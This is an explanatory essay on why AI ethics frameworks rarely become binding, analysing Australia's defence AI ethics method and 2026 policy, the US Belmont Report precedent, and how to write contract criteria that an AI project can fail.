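# Why AI ethics frameworks written for militaries and companies rarely become binding rules

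## What these frameworks are and what would make one binding

An AI ethics framework is a document that sets out how people should build, buy and use artificial intelligence. Defence ministries, technology companies, professional associations and international organisations have published hundreds of them, most since 2017. They range from a single page of values to dozens of pages of questions, forms and test requirements.

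A framework is binding when a named party must comply with it, somebody can stop the project if that party does not, and a breach has a consequence. Few published frameworks meet all of these conditions, though the rest can still matter. The World Bank, comparing ways of governing AI, notes that a company's own rules can change its practice directly if the company builds them into its business model and culture, but that such rules are non-binding and open to "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language for show. An official deciding whether a surveillance drone may enter service cannot tell from a framework's wording whether it will change practice or is only for show. That depends on who backs the framework and when in the project they can act.

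### The kinds of framework

Principles are short statements of value, for example that an AI system should be reliable or that a human should answer for its decisions. A team has to keep them in mind but usually doesn't submit anything. A checklist turns the same values into questions, which the team answers with a yes, a no or a few lines of text. A risk matrix is a grid that rates each risk by combining a likelihood category with a severity category. The team lists what could go wrong, places each item on the grid and proposes a remedy for the worst.

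An assurance plan is a document that a contractor delivers as part of its contract, explaining how its system will meet legal and ethical requirements. An advisory board has a charter that defines its remit; the team presents its project to the board and receives an opinion. A release policy requires a company's product team to show that certain conditions hold before customers get the product. AI companies' release policies often include release thresholds, which are stated levels of capability or risk at which the company commits to add safeguards or withhold a model.

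Organisations often combine several kinds of framework. Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, the defence department's research arm, put a checklist, a risk matrix and an assurance plan into one report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*. More paperwork does not necessarily make a framework more binding. A long assurance plan binds nobody if no contract requires it, but a legislature can make a single sentence of principle binding on a whole industry by enacting it.

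### How many there are

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019), the best-known count of these frameworks, analysed 84 documents and found that they agreed on core principles but diverged widely on how to put them into practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2022) later hand-coded 200 documents, 61 of them from 2018. It classed 98% as soft law, meaning guidelines without legal obligation, and found stricter, legally binding proposals in only 4.5% (a document could contain both). Part of the explanation is that only governments can make law, but even among the government documents, only 18.7% proposed binding rules. Only 2% of the whole sample offered practical tools for carrying out the principles.

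The largest later count appears in the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which draws on a database of 734 AI initiatives as of 2024. The initiatives come from public, private and non-profit bodies and span 78 countries as well as regional organisations. The database includes many types of policy instrument, so its total is not directly comparable with the 84 guidelines counted in 2019.

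The share of AI frameworks that are binding depends heavily on which ones are counted. In a survey of 135 countries, the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, found that 164 of 215 recent AI-related frameworks were non-binding. Yet Systems of Public Algorithms (2025), a project at the University of the Andes in Bogotá, classed 52% of its 113 instruments as binding. The second collection covers only rules on the public sector's own use of AI, and many of those are directives and internal policies. Much of the difference is probably because a government can order its own employees to comply far more easily than it can order an industry to.

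A rule's legal form does not determine whether anyone enforces it. *In the realm of paper tigers* (Haas and Gießler, 2020) reviewed the more than 160 guidelines in an inventory kept by the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch and found practical enforcement mechanisms in ten. A more recent essay, *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, scores 21 prominent instruments on how well they cover 29 kinds of risk. Only 2% of the scores reach the top grade, which is for provisions backed by enforcement. Almost all of those scores belong to European Union law, and no company policy earns the top grade on any risk. The scores are one person's judgement, but like the 2020 review, they suggest that enforcement is rare.

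### The ladder of authority

Frameworks have five levels of authority, from weakest to strongest: commissioned reports, voluntary guidance, internal policies, contract terms and statutes.

A commissioned report is advice from people an organisation has paid or convened. Nobody can enforce it because the organisation has not adopted it, and officials can ignore it without having to repeal it. The Australian method is a report of this kind, with a disclaimer that it reports the outcomes of a workshop and does not represent an official position.

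Voluntary guidance is advice that an organisation has adopted and recommends to others. The publisher can withdraw or rewrite it at will, and the only penalty for ignoring it is embarrassment. Haas and Gießler give the example of the IEEE, the world's largest professional association of engineers. Many engineers at Facebook, Google and Twitter belonged to it, but their employers decided what they built, and the companies did not implement the IEEE's ethics guidelines.

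An internal policy is an order from an organisation's leaders to their own staff. Managers enforce it through approvals, budgets and discipline. The same leaders can repeal it, generally without asking anyone outside, and an outsider harmed by a breach can seldom sue on the policy itself. Examples include company release policies and the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1*, a directive on how British defence teams develop and use AI. The directive leaves room for delay, because teams that cannot yet meet its requirements are to "understand the risk and plan a route to compliance".

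A contract term gives a second party the power to enforce a commitment. A buyer can reject the delivery, withhold payment, terminate the contract or go to court. A supplier can hold its customer to a usage policy, which sets out what the supplier's AI may not be used for. Neither side can normally delete the term alone, but both can agree to amend it, and the party it protects can choose not to enforce it. The term also ends with the contract, so it does not cover the next purchase unless someone writes it in again.

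A statute is the most binding form a framework can take. Regulators, prosecutors and courts enforce it, and only the legislature can repeal it, although a law may let ministers grant exemptions. International statutes on AI are scarce. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) examines 13 documents issued since 2018 by bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO, and the EU's AI Act is the only regulation among them. The Act does not apply to systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes, so binding rules on a European defence ministry's military AI have to come from elsewhere.

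A document's label does not establish how binding it is. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, files one instrument on public tenders for AI under "Regulations, guidelines and standards" in its database of national policies, but marks it non-binding. A more binding document does not necessarily have more effect, either. A statute without inspectors may change less than an internal policy whose enforcer can block a launch. *Most AI governance doesn't govern* similarly argues that without enforcement, a mandatory instrument differs less from a detailed voluntary one than the formal labels suggest.

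### Five questions to put to any framework

Because titles and legal form mislead, it helps to ask the same five things of every framework:

1. Who must comply?
2. What triggers the duty?
3. Who can stop the project?
4. What follows a breach?
5. Who can waive or repeal the rule?

The first, third and fourth questions test whether the framework binds. The second matters because a duty never falls due unless something triggers it. The answer to the fifth shows how long the rule will last under pressure. A waiver here means formal permission from a named authority to skip a requirement. The official or office named in answer to the third question is the framework's owner, provided it has the authority, staff and duty to enforce the rule.

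The MIT AI Risk Initiative sorted documents in a similar way for its *AI Governance Map*. It used a language model to label about 1,000 governance documents, most of them from the United States, by who proposes each one, who must comply, who enforces it and who monitors its effect. Those roles overlap with much of what is considered here but leave out the trigger and the waiver, either of which can make a strictly worded rule fail.

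A hypothetical voluntary checklist for software that picks out vehicles in drone video includes this question: "Has the team considered whether its test footage represents the places where the system will operate?" The binding version would be: "Before the ministry accepts the system, the contractor must show the chief of testing that the system reaches the contract's accuracy figure in every terrain the contract lists. If the contractor does not, the chief of testing must refuse acceptance and the ministry must withhold payment. Only the deputy minister may waive this requirement, in writing and for one delivery at a time."

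| Question | Voluntary form | Binding form |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | "The team", with no person named | The contractor |
| What triggers the duty? | Nothing; the team may open the checklist late or never | Delivery of the system for acceptance |
| Who can stop the project? | Nobody | The chief of testing |
| What follows a breach? | A "no" or a blank on a form | Refusal of the system and no payment |
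| Who can waive or repeal the rule? | The team can skip the item; the publisher can delete it | The deputy minister can waive it once; removing it takes a contract amendment |

The two versions express the same concern, but a team could honestly answer "yes" to the first after a five-minute conversation. The second is also easy to weaken without changing its accuracy figure. If the test is required "before full operational use" instead of at acceptance, the system may spend a year on trial in the field before anyone checks it. If the programme manager, who answers for the delivery date, can waive the test, then the person with the most reason to skip it has the power to do so.

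A binding rule may still be a bad one. If the contract lists the wrong terrains or sets the required accuracy too low, the chief of testing can pass a dangerous system while following the rule exactly.

### Where a framework can take hold

A gate is a point that a project cannot pass without approval. Defence purchases have many. An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* lays out the traditional American sequence for major equipment. Officials first take a "materiel development decision", which starts the study of possible solutions to a military need. At Milestone A they let the programme mature its technology and reduce risk. Milestone B starts full engineering development, and Milestone C starts production and deployment. The equipment then reaches initial and later full operational capability, followed by years of use and maintenance. Along the way the defence department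 invites proposals, chooses a contractor and signs a contract.

Each of these steps is a chance to enforce a framework. The invitation for proposals can require bidders to submit an assurance plan, and the contract can oblige the winner to carry it out. At a milestone, the deciding official can demand evidence before releasing the programme into its next phase. Officials can also withhold approval when the finished product is due to be accepted or fielded. A weapon may also undergo a legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of states party to the Protocol.

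AcqNotes' *Milestone Matrix* lists the documents that a programme must produce at each milestone and marks them as statutory or regulatory. The acquisition strategy, for instance, is regulatory, while the programme baseline is statutory at several milestones. Congress could remove a statutory document from the list, and the department itself could remove a regulatory one. An ethics assessment that is not on any such list depends on the goodwill of whoever runs the programme.

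Advising on whether a project proceeds is different from controlling that decision. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, guidance for the Defense Department's purchasing staff, states that certain organisations involved around Milestone A are not decision bodies and do not displace the authority of the programme manager or the executives above. If an ethics board had the same status, a project could go ahead despite its objections.

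The approval points where an ethics requirement could be enforced also change. The journal article describes a faster route for rapid development that is exempt from the usual requirements process and acquisition policies, so a framework tied only to those policies would not cover anything developed that way. In November 2025 the department, by then renamed the Department of War, began replacing its acquisition system with a "Warfighting Acquisition System", as Covington's *From DAS to WAS* (2025) recounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a draft of the governing memo required every process, board and review to be justified by how it speeds up delivery. Authority is passing to "portfolio acquisition executives", and the Air Force (2026) gave its own executives that title in July. Anyone attaching an ethics requirement to an American military purchase now has to find out who currently controls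 approval, and should expect to defend the time the requirement takes.

A single check at the end of development is not enough for an AI system. Engineers traditionally test a system by defining the right response for every condition they expect it to meet. The Defence Science and Technology Group points out that for AI, the list of conditions and responses is too large to write down in full. Participants in its workshop therefore wanted testing to be repeated throughout design and use.

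A commercial release has fewer formal steps, and they vary by company. Typically a product team proposes a feature and managers fund it. The team obtains data, then trains a model or licenses one from a supplier. It tests the result internally, then lawyers, security staff and others with a say in the decision take part in a launch review. The company may then release the product to a small group of users, widen access in stages and keep updating it. Funding, access to data, the launch review and each widening of access can all serve as gates. A supplier's usage policy may add another.

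The main difference from a defence purchase is that the builder and the approver usually work for the same company. A ministry that rejects a delivery keeps its money, but a firm that blocks its own launch gives up revenue, and the executive who decides whether to launch may also be responsible for the sales target. Online products also change week by week, so a rule that applies only at launch will not cover an update that adds a risky function six months later. A company can switch off a service that it hosts itself, but if it has published the model's weights (the files needed to run the model), other people hold copies it cannot switch off, so any check has to come before publication.

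## Commissioning: how the Australian defence checklist stayed a report

Advice changes a project only if someone with authority adopts it. In 2021 the Australian defence department's research arm published practical tools for managing the ethical risks of military AI. The department's own AI policy, issued five years later, included none of them.

### The workshop and the report

The work began in 2018, when staff of Plan Jericho, a Royal Australian Air Force modernisation programme, decided that defence needed a better understanding of AI ethics and a framework for it, and started planning a workshop. The Defence Science and Technology Group and the Trusted Autonomous Systems Defence Cooperative Research Centre, a government-funded research body, joined them in early 2019. The Capability Acquisition and Sustainment Group, which buys the department's major equipment, was not an organiser.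 The report's list of organisations that attended includes the department's lawyers and recruiters but not this group.

From 30 July to 1 August 2019, 104 people from 45 organisations met in Canberra. They included officers, philosophers, engineers from arms companies and representatives of the International Committee of the Red Cross. The organisers seated them at eight tables, most devoted to one use of AI, such as applying force, logistics or personnel management. Participants typed "hypotheses", propositions that a reasonable person could accept or reject, into an online platform. They attached evidence and rated one another's, and the best contributor won a prize. The organisers encouraged people to post ideas they did not believe. Afterwards they sorted the results into five "facets" (responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability) and 20 topics.

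This was a sensible way to gather a wide range of views, but it could not produce a commitment because none of the participants had agreed to act on the results. The organisers wrote the three tools themselves, and the tools were still under internal review when the report, *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, came out on 16 February 2021.

From the start, the department avoided committing itself to the findings. The report carried a disclaimer, and the media release from the Australian Department of Defence (2021) presented the findings as support for the "potential development" of policy. Air Vice-Marshal Cath Roberts, then head of air force capability, was more enthusiastic and suggested applying the tools to projects such as the Loyal Wingman, an uncrewed aircraft. That week, iTnews reported in *Defence considers ethical checklist for AI* that the department's AI projects "could soon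 be subject to" the checklist.

The organisers had reasons for publishing only a starting point. Participants had pointed out that existing AI principles could contradict one another and needed a clear method and governance behind them, so the report offers questions instead of another list of principles. It drew on a single workshop, and its authors expected later research and consultation to produce something more comprehensive. They also worried that adopting AI too slowly could leave Australia at a military disadvantage, and that adopting it without enough research could cause inadvertent harm.

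That is a fair case, because turning the output of one workshop straight into a contract condition would have been rash. But as a starting point, the report needed a next step. It was meant to support the development of policy, doctrine and project management, yet it didn't name an official who had to answer it or set a date for the answer.

### The three tools

The checklist has six items. A project team must:

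1. describe the military context in which the AI will operate;
2. explain the types of decision it will support;
3. explain how it will work with human operators, and what will guard against misuse;
4. explain which ethical framework the team is using;
5. employ subject-matter experts to guide development;
6. use appropriate methods of verification and validation to reduce risk.

Four of the six ask for a description or an explanation. A team that describes a reckless design accurately has completed them.

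The Ethical AI Risk Matrix is a table with eight columns: activity, ethical issue, risk, actions, timeline, outcome, assignee and status. It is simpler than the usual risk matrix because it has a single column for the risk rating instead of separate scales for likelihood and severity. This avoids the known problems of combining two rough scales, but it gives teams no guidance on what counts as "high". The last two columns are the most useful for enforcement because they show who is assigned each action and how far it has progressed.

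The matrix rates the risk "to the project objectives" if the team does not address the issue. In the report's worked example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm and the rating is high. The expected outcome is a lower risk to the AI project, for instance through more "stakeholder buy-in". The matrix has no column for the risk to the people whom a biased system might misjudge.

The Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan is the tool closest to a binding requirement. The report contains a draft "data item description" for it, a template that sets out the required contents of a document a contractor must deliver under a contract. The contractor would explain how operators work with the software, what prevents misuse, which ethical frameworks and experts it relied on, and how it supervises its subcontractors. It would also name the design milestones at which it will run legal and ethical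 tests. The department would use the plan to follow progress, assess risk and prepare its legal reviews of weapons.

The template uses mandatory wording throughout, such as "shall describe" and "shall identify", but it carries a notice at the top that it is only an example and has not been approved for official use. It lists one applicable document, an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with four Xs in place of a reference number. The department had adopted no such framework. The organisers intended to circulate the template for comment before anyone considered it for contracts.

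A contractor would have to produce the plan only where "an ethical risk assessment is above a certain threshold". The description of the tools includes no figure for the threshold, no scale for measuring it, and nobody to judge whether a project has crossed it. According to the summary, the plan is for "larger programs", but it gives no size. If a project team rates its own risks in the matrix, it can stay under any threshold based on those ratings by scoring them low. A simple rule could have worked, such as making the plan compulsory for any system that helps to select targets and having an engineer from outside the project decide doubtful cases.

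### The trial

*Case Study* (Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan, 2022) describes the first formal application of the method, which ran from 16 November 2020 to 14 February 2021 and ended two days before the department published the method. Dianna Gaetjens, on secondment from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, was the only person assigned to the work full time. Kate Devitt, the method's lead author, co-wrote the case study.

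The trial applied the method to a hypothetical command and control system that would let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles at once. The system was modelled on Allied IMPACT, a research system built by Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. In a 2018 exercise, one operator used Allied IMPACT to manage 17 vehicles. Its developers never meant to deploy it, so no purchase or fielding decision depended on the findings of the method's trial.

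Gaetjens read the technical documents, interviewed specialists and watched a demonstration. She then examined the system under each of the 20 topics and wrote seven scenarios in which something goes wrong, such as an operator receiving conflicting information. The exercise raised good design questions, which developers can easily act on before a system is built. If the software offers an operator only a short list of possible actions and none of them is right, is the operator to blame for a bad outcome? If the system hides information from an operator under stress and the information later proves vital, who is responsible?

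The trial was less of a test of the tools. It used an adapted version of the checklist and left out both the matrix and the assurance plan, the two that assign actions to named people or impose duties on a contractor. Even so, Gaetjens and colleagues found several things hard:

- There were too many topics for the time available, and not all of them mattered for the system in hand.
- Terms such as "governance" and "accountability" had unusual meanings, and "ethical risk" had no definition.
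- The descriptions of the three tools were too thin to follow without a guidebook and worked examples.
- The link between the 20 topics and the three tools was not direct enough. They suggested boiling each topic down to three or four questions for use with the checklist.
- The topic called accountability dealt mainly with keeping records, and not with who answers for a decision.

To address the first problem, they proposed rating each topic from 1 to 3, with 3 marking a significant risk that "requires addressing before deployment". The rating could have become the missing threshold if it had an owner outside the project. But as they describe it, the rating is a way to decide where a short-staffed analyst should spend time.

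They also count the method's flexibility as a strength, and tell users they can pick the parts that suit their system. That is good advice for an analyst exploring a design, but it would be a serious weakness in a rule, because a team under deadline could drop the parts it was likely to fail.

Gaetjens and colleagues' most important recommendation was that the department develop a framework for when operators and commanders are held responsible for decisions made by or with AI, and what they need to know for that to be fair. They had not had time to check existing policies, and acknowledged that these might already cover part of this.

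### The case for building it into purchasing

The method's lead author soon argued for the missing step. In *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence*, Devitt and Copeland (2021) confirm that Australia had no AI governance framework specific to defence. The country had eight voluntary AI ethics principles for civilian use, but these gave the armed forces no guidance on matters such as the control of weapons or proportionality, the rule that expected harm to civilians must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

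Their argument starts from how the department buys equipment. The process has four phases, separated by government decisions: strategy and concepts, risk mitigation and requirement setting, acquisition, and service and disposal. Much military AI now comes out of civilian research, so a supplier may have made the important design choices before the department first sees the product. A legal or ethical fault found during acquisition is then expensive to fix. If the department published its requirements early, suppliers could design for them, and at each decision point officials could see from the assurance plan what the contractor had done.

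This is a strong argument for timing, and it explains why industry might welcome the extra paperwork. But it depends on a policy framework that defines the department's legal and ethical requirements, which Devitt and Copeland write that the department needs and which the method could not supply. Without one, a contractor filling in the plan has nothing definite to comply with. Devitt and Copeland point to the New South Wales government, which had gone further by publishing an assurance framework that requires AI projects to undergo an ethical risk assessment.

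### Later use

Devitt and Copeland list three early uses of the method: the trial, a test within a research partnership of allied countries, and adoption by the company Athena AI. No published Australian defence contract appears to have required the assurance plan.

Athena AI is the most substantial of the three. Its software looks for people and objects that an attacker may not lawfully target, such as civilians, people surrendering and buildings with protected symbols, and alerts the operator. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) describe the project in a short article that shares the method's title. Lawyers, ethicists and engineers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept an ethical risk matrix that named a person and a date for each remedy. At every milestone, the team used the matrix to check which risks it had dealt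 with, which a design change had removed and which it still had to watch.

So the matrix can be used routinely in a government-funded project. It is less clear how far this supports the method, because the Athena project began in 2018 and some of its practices went into the method. Two of the article's authors had also written the method, and another worked for the company. The article reports no milestone that the matrix delayed.

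The company also had its own reasons to do the work. Its product would have to pass a legal review before Australia could use it as part of a weapon system, and it sold the software on its ability to help armed forces obey the law. Roberson and colleagues say the reputation it earned brought in business. A firm selling a faster targeting system would have less of that incentive. Roberson and colleagues conclude that wider use in industry and defence will require mandates, for instance in acquisition and testing.

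### What the 2026 policy kept

When a parliamentary committee looked into military AI, the department was still working on a policy. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*, a chapter of a report completed in November 2024, the department said it was drawing on sources including the national ethics principles, the policy of Australia's signals intelligence agency, and British and American policies. It did not name the method, though its list was not exhaustive. A research group at the University of Queensland told the committee that the department's management of AI policy had been "confused and convoluted", and asked for more openness about who was responsible for it.

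The Australian Department of Defence answered that request in its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025). The document is dated 2025 but reached the public in March 2026, when Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) described it as a new release. The policy requires that AI use be lawful, follow five principles and have controls proportionate to its risk.

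| Subject | The method (2021) | The Policy Settings (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Workshop report | Department policy |
| Who answers for the system | A question for each team; the matrix assigns single actions | An Accountable Officer at every stage |
| Handover between stages | Not part of the three tools | Documented transfer; the outgoing officer must first communicate risks, limitations and controls |
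| Checklist | Six items | None |
| Risk matrix | Eight columns | None; officers must document and accept risks, in no set format |
| Contractor's assurance plan | Draft template | None |
| Threshold | "A certain threshold", without a figure | Controls "proportionate" to consequences, without a figure |
| Legal review of weapons | The plan would feed into it | Staff must seek legal advice "at the earliest opportunity" |
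| Monitoring of compliance | No office assigned | The Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre is to develop mechanisms |

The main addition is the Accountable Officer, an identifiable official who answers for an AI system at its current stage. The department gives capability managers and design authorities as examples. When a system moves from acquisition into service, a different officer takes over, and the department requires a record of the transfer. The first officer stays accountable for earlier decisions, and delegating a task does not shift the accountability. Someone investigating a failure in 2030 should therefore be able to find out who accepted which risk, and when. This provides much of the accountability framework that Gaetjens and colleagues had wanted, but it does not settle how much an operator must understand about a recommendation before it is fair to blame them for following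 it.

The policy contains none of the three tools. Its list of related documents includes the signals agency's framework and the national ethics principles, but not the method. The policy shares some of the method's concerns, such as traceability and human responsibility, but these are common to so many frameworks that they are weak evidence of influence. The department may also have checklists or templates in unpublished internal procedures, since the policy refers to more detailed processes and training beneath it.

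To answer the five questions from the previous section, nobody has to comply with the method. Nothing triggers the checklist or the matrix, and the threshold that triggers the plan is undefined. Nobody can use the method to stop a project, and a breach has no consequence, so there is nothing to waive.

The Policy Settings do better on who must comply and when. All personnel of the department, the armed forces and the Australian Submarine Agency must comply, but suppliers are bound only by what the department writes into their contracts. The duties apply from research to decommissioning, and each change of Accountable Officer triggers a specific duty.

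The policy is unclear about who can stop a project. An officer must "document and accept" a system's risks, which suggests that the officer could decline to accept them. But the department does not say what would happen next, or whether a superior could appoint someone more willing. The firmest power to stop a project is in the older legal review of weapons. The department told the parliamentary committee that it will not deploy a weapon that it cannot use lawfully. That review covers weapons and methods of warfare, so it would not catch, for example, an unfair system for ranking candidates for promotion.

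The policy sets no penalty of its own for a breach, though parliamentary committees and the Auditor-General can expose a failure, and the official responsible may face ordinary discipline. The policy also has no waiver procedure. The department promises to update the settings as technology and government policy change, and it can do so without asking Parliament. On the ladder of authority, the policy is an internal policy, two rungs above the method. How much it binds will depend largely on what the Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre builds, because the centre's role so far is to develop "mechanisms to monitor and assure compliance".

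Three months after the release, *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), an essay in The Strategist, argued that money for AI was spread across almost every line of the defence budget while governance had not kept up. It proposed, among other measures, thresholds that would slow AI-assisted decisions at points where a conflict could escalate. These would apply to commanders in a crisis, whereas the method's threshold would have applied to suppliers before delivery. Both kinds of threshold need a stated level and someone with the authority to decide that a case has reached it.

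### A commission that a minister had to answer

The United States dealt with the problem of unanswered advice half a century ago in another field, research on human subjects. In 1972 the press revealed that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had for decades withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to study the disease. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created a commission of eleven members, no more than five of whom could themselves be researchers on human subjects. The commission had to identify the ethical principles that should govern such research, develop guidelines, and recommend administrative action to the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, whose department paid for much of the research.

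Section 205 of the Act gave the Secretary 60 days after receiving a recommendation to publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and invite comments. Within another 180 days, the Secretary had to decide whether the proposed action was appropriate. The Secretary then had to act as quickly as was feasible or, if the decision was that the action was not appropriate, publish that decision with adequate reasons.

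The Secretary could reject a recommendation but was legally required to respond to it. Congress added pressure by barring the department from funding most research on living human fetuses until the commission had reported on the subject. The commission did so in 1975, and the department issued rules the same year.

The commission's best-known product, the Belmont Report, sets out the principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, and applies them to informed consent, the weighing of risks against benefits, and the selection of subjects. Unlike most of the commission's reports, it made no specific proposals for administrative action. The commission asked the department to adopt it whole, as a statement of policy, and the department published it in April 1979. The commission had dealt with administrative procedures in a separate report on institutional review boards, the committees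 that approve research at universities and hospitals.

In 1981 the department, by then called Health and Human Services, revised its research regulations in response to the commission's work. The rules require a review board to confirm, before it approves a study, that the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits, that subjects are selected equitably and that the researchers will seek informed consent. In 1991 fifteen federal departments and agencies, including the Department of Defense, adopted a shared version known as the Common Rule. An institution's managers cannot approve a study that the board has rejected, and a department can suspend or end funding when an institution breaks the rules. A department head can waive requirements, but since a revision in 2017 any procedures used instead must be consistent with the Belmont principles.

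The duty to respond only partly explains the outcome. The scandal had made inaction politically damaging. The department already had regulations on human research, issued weeks before the Act passed, and it could attach conditions to its grants. The same Act directed it to require review boards at the institutions it funded, so it already had ways to enforce the principles when they arrived.

The duty did not guarantee a result either. The commission reported on research with children in 1977, but the final rules followed only in 1983. After the commission's 1978 report on research with people in mental institutions, the department proposed regulations but never completed them.

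Still, the Australian method had no equivalent of even the weaker duty. Its organisers could have asked for one before the workshop, in the terms of reference, which set out a commission's task and who will receive the result. A suitable clause might read: "The head of acquisition will publish the recommendations within 60 days. Within a further 180 days the head of acquisition will accept, amend or reject each one, with reasons, and will name the policy or contract template that each accepted recommendation changes and the date of the change."

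Under that clause, the department would have had to announce by mid-October 2021 whether it would put the assurance plan into its contracts. It might well have refused, because the plan was so unfinished, but a refusal would have produced a list of objections to work on. Either answer would have let contractors know whether to prepare for the requirement. An organiser who cannot get a senior official to sign such a clause also learns, before spending three days and the time of 104 people, that the department may not be willing to commit to a decision.

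## Writing criteria that a project can fail

The Australian checklist would have stopped very few projects even if the defence department had made it compulsory. A rule can stop a project only if somebody writes down, before testing starts, what result counts as a failure.

### From a principle to a test

A drafter turns a principle into a test in six steps. The principle names a value. The criterion restates that value as a property that a particular system either has or lacks. The measure is the quantity an inspector observes, and the threshold is the level at which the system passes. The evidence is the material the inspector examines. The consequence is what happens to the project if it fails.

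"Traceable" is a useful word to practise on because it appears in many frameworks and sounds technical enough to be testable already. Even binding rules often use the word without defining what would satisfy it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to establish measures to ensure that the data their automated systems use and generate are "traceable, protected and accessed appropriately". It sets no level of traceability, so a department that keeps any sort of log can argue that it has complied.

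Take again the hypothetical ministry that is buying software to pick out vehicles in drone video. Its drafter could work through the steps like this:

| Step | Result for "traceable" |
|---|---|
| Principle | The system is traceable |
| Criterion | An investigator can reconstruct how any alert came about |
| Measure | The number of sampled alerts that an outside inspector can reconstruct, at 30 minutes each |
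| Threshold | At least 196 out of 200 |
| Evidence | The system's logs, and screen recordings that the ministry makes itself |
| Consequence | The ministry refuses the system and pays nothing until it passes |

The clause in the contract might then read: "Before the ministry accepts the system, the chief of testing will pick 200 alerts at random from the ministry's screen recordings of the trial. For each alert, an inspector from outside the project will have 30 minutes to establish from the system's logs which footage and model version produced it and what the operator did next. If the inspector fails on more than four alerts, the chief of testing must refuse the system, and the ministry must withhold payment until the system passes a new test."

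The screen recordings are needed because they can show alerts that the system never logged. These are the worst failures, and a sample drawn from the contractor's own logs would miss them. The inspector comes from outside because a developer who remembers the trial can fill gaps in the record from memory, which an investigator three years later won't be able to do.

The drafter also has to set the threshold and the sample size together. Suppose the system loses track of one alert in 20 on average. If the inspector tested 20 alerts and allowed no failures, the system would still pass about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). With 200 alerts and four failures allowed, it would pass less than 3% of the time, while a system that loses one alert in 100 would pass about 95% of the time. Testing 200 alerts takes up to 100 hours of an inspector's work, which the ministry has to budget for.

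The clause covers only part of what people mean by traceability and doesn't address safety. Software could meet it by keeping flawless records of thousands of mistaken alerts, so a separate clause is needed to set a numerical standard for accuracy.

Some values have no measure that everyone will accept. An official who makes "model objectivity" a criterion for buying AI has to decide what testers will ask the model and who will judge the answers, and people will dispute both choices. A drafter can still write a procedure that a project can fail. The rule might require three named reviewers from outside the supplier to approve the system in writing, and treat a missing signature as a failure.

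### What codes and checklists do by themselves

Most frameworks stop at the first step, a list of principles. An experiment gives some idea of what such a list achieves without the other five steps. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing. A questionnaire asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then chose between two courses of action, or answered "unsure", in 11 situations.

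Seeing the ethics code made no statistically significant difference in any situation, for students or professionals. Five of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have put company data on a personal hard drive to work at home, compared with six of the 56 who did not see it. Another situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when they detected an emissions test. In that one, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not.

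The experiment is good evidence against a large effect from the code, but poor evidence against a modest one. The comparison group had also heard an ethical message, so the study compared a detailed code with a general appeal to act ethically. The sample was small. In one situation about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same option, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The study also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. Several earlier experiments in other fields had found that codes reduced unethical choices.

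In a side result that deserves a larger study, none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal said they would write the cheating software, while some of the others did. The researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about the scandal, so these students may have differed in other ways. But the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then, and a story about a consequence may have influenced them more than a statement of principle.

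Checklists go further than codes because they give a team something to do. In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) designed one with the people who would use it, 48 practitioners from 12 technology companies. They began with 14 interviews, drafted a checklist, and revised it after each of two rounds of workshops. The draft covered six stages of a product's life, from first idea to updates after launch, with six to fourteen items for each.

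The practitioners said that fairness work depended on individuals who cared about it and who risked their careers by slowing a launch. One described being the "annoying squeaky wheel" because there was no checkpoint where anyone was supposed to speak up. Many thought a formal checklist would make it easier to raise a concern. They also wanted the checklist to fit the points where their teams already paused, which amounts to asking for a review that a project must pass before continuing.

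But several feared a checklist with numerical targets, which one said would be "easy to game, without making things more fair". Madaio and colleagues therefore left thresholds out. Teams using their checklist "scrutinize" a design for possible harms and "define fairness criteria" of their own. This is reasonable for a tool meant to start a discussion, since a chatbot and a credit-scoring system need different measures, but it also means that no product can fail the checklist.

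One small change would be to have each team define its own fairness criterion before it sees any results and file it with a reviewer outside the team, who would hold the launch if the product missed it. The team would keep its flexibility but could not choose a criterion that the product had already passed.

The same interviews include one employee's account of a voluntary check that became a condition for release. Teams at first would not delay a product over problems for disabled users, the employee recalled, "and now they definitely block shipping" when a review finds one. The company had a clear list for accessibility, and it did not matter if only one person asked for the review.

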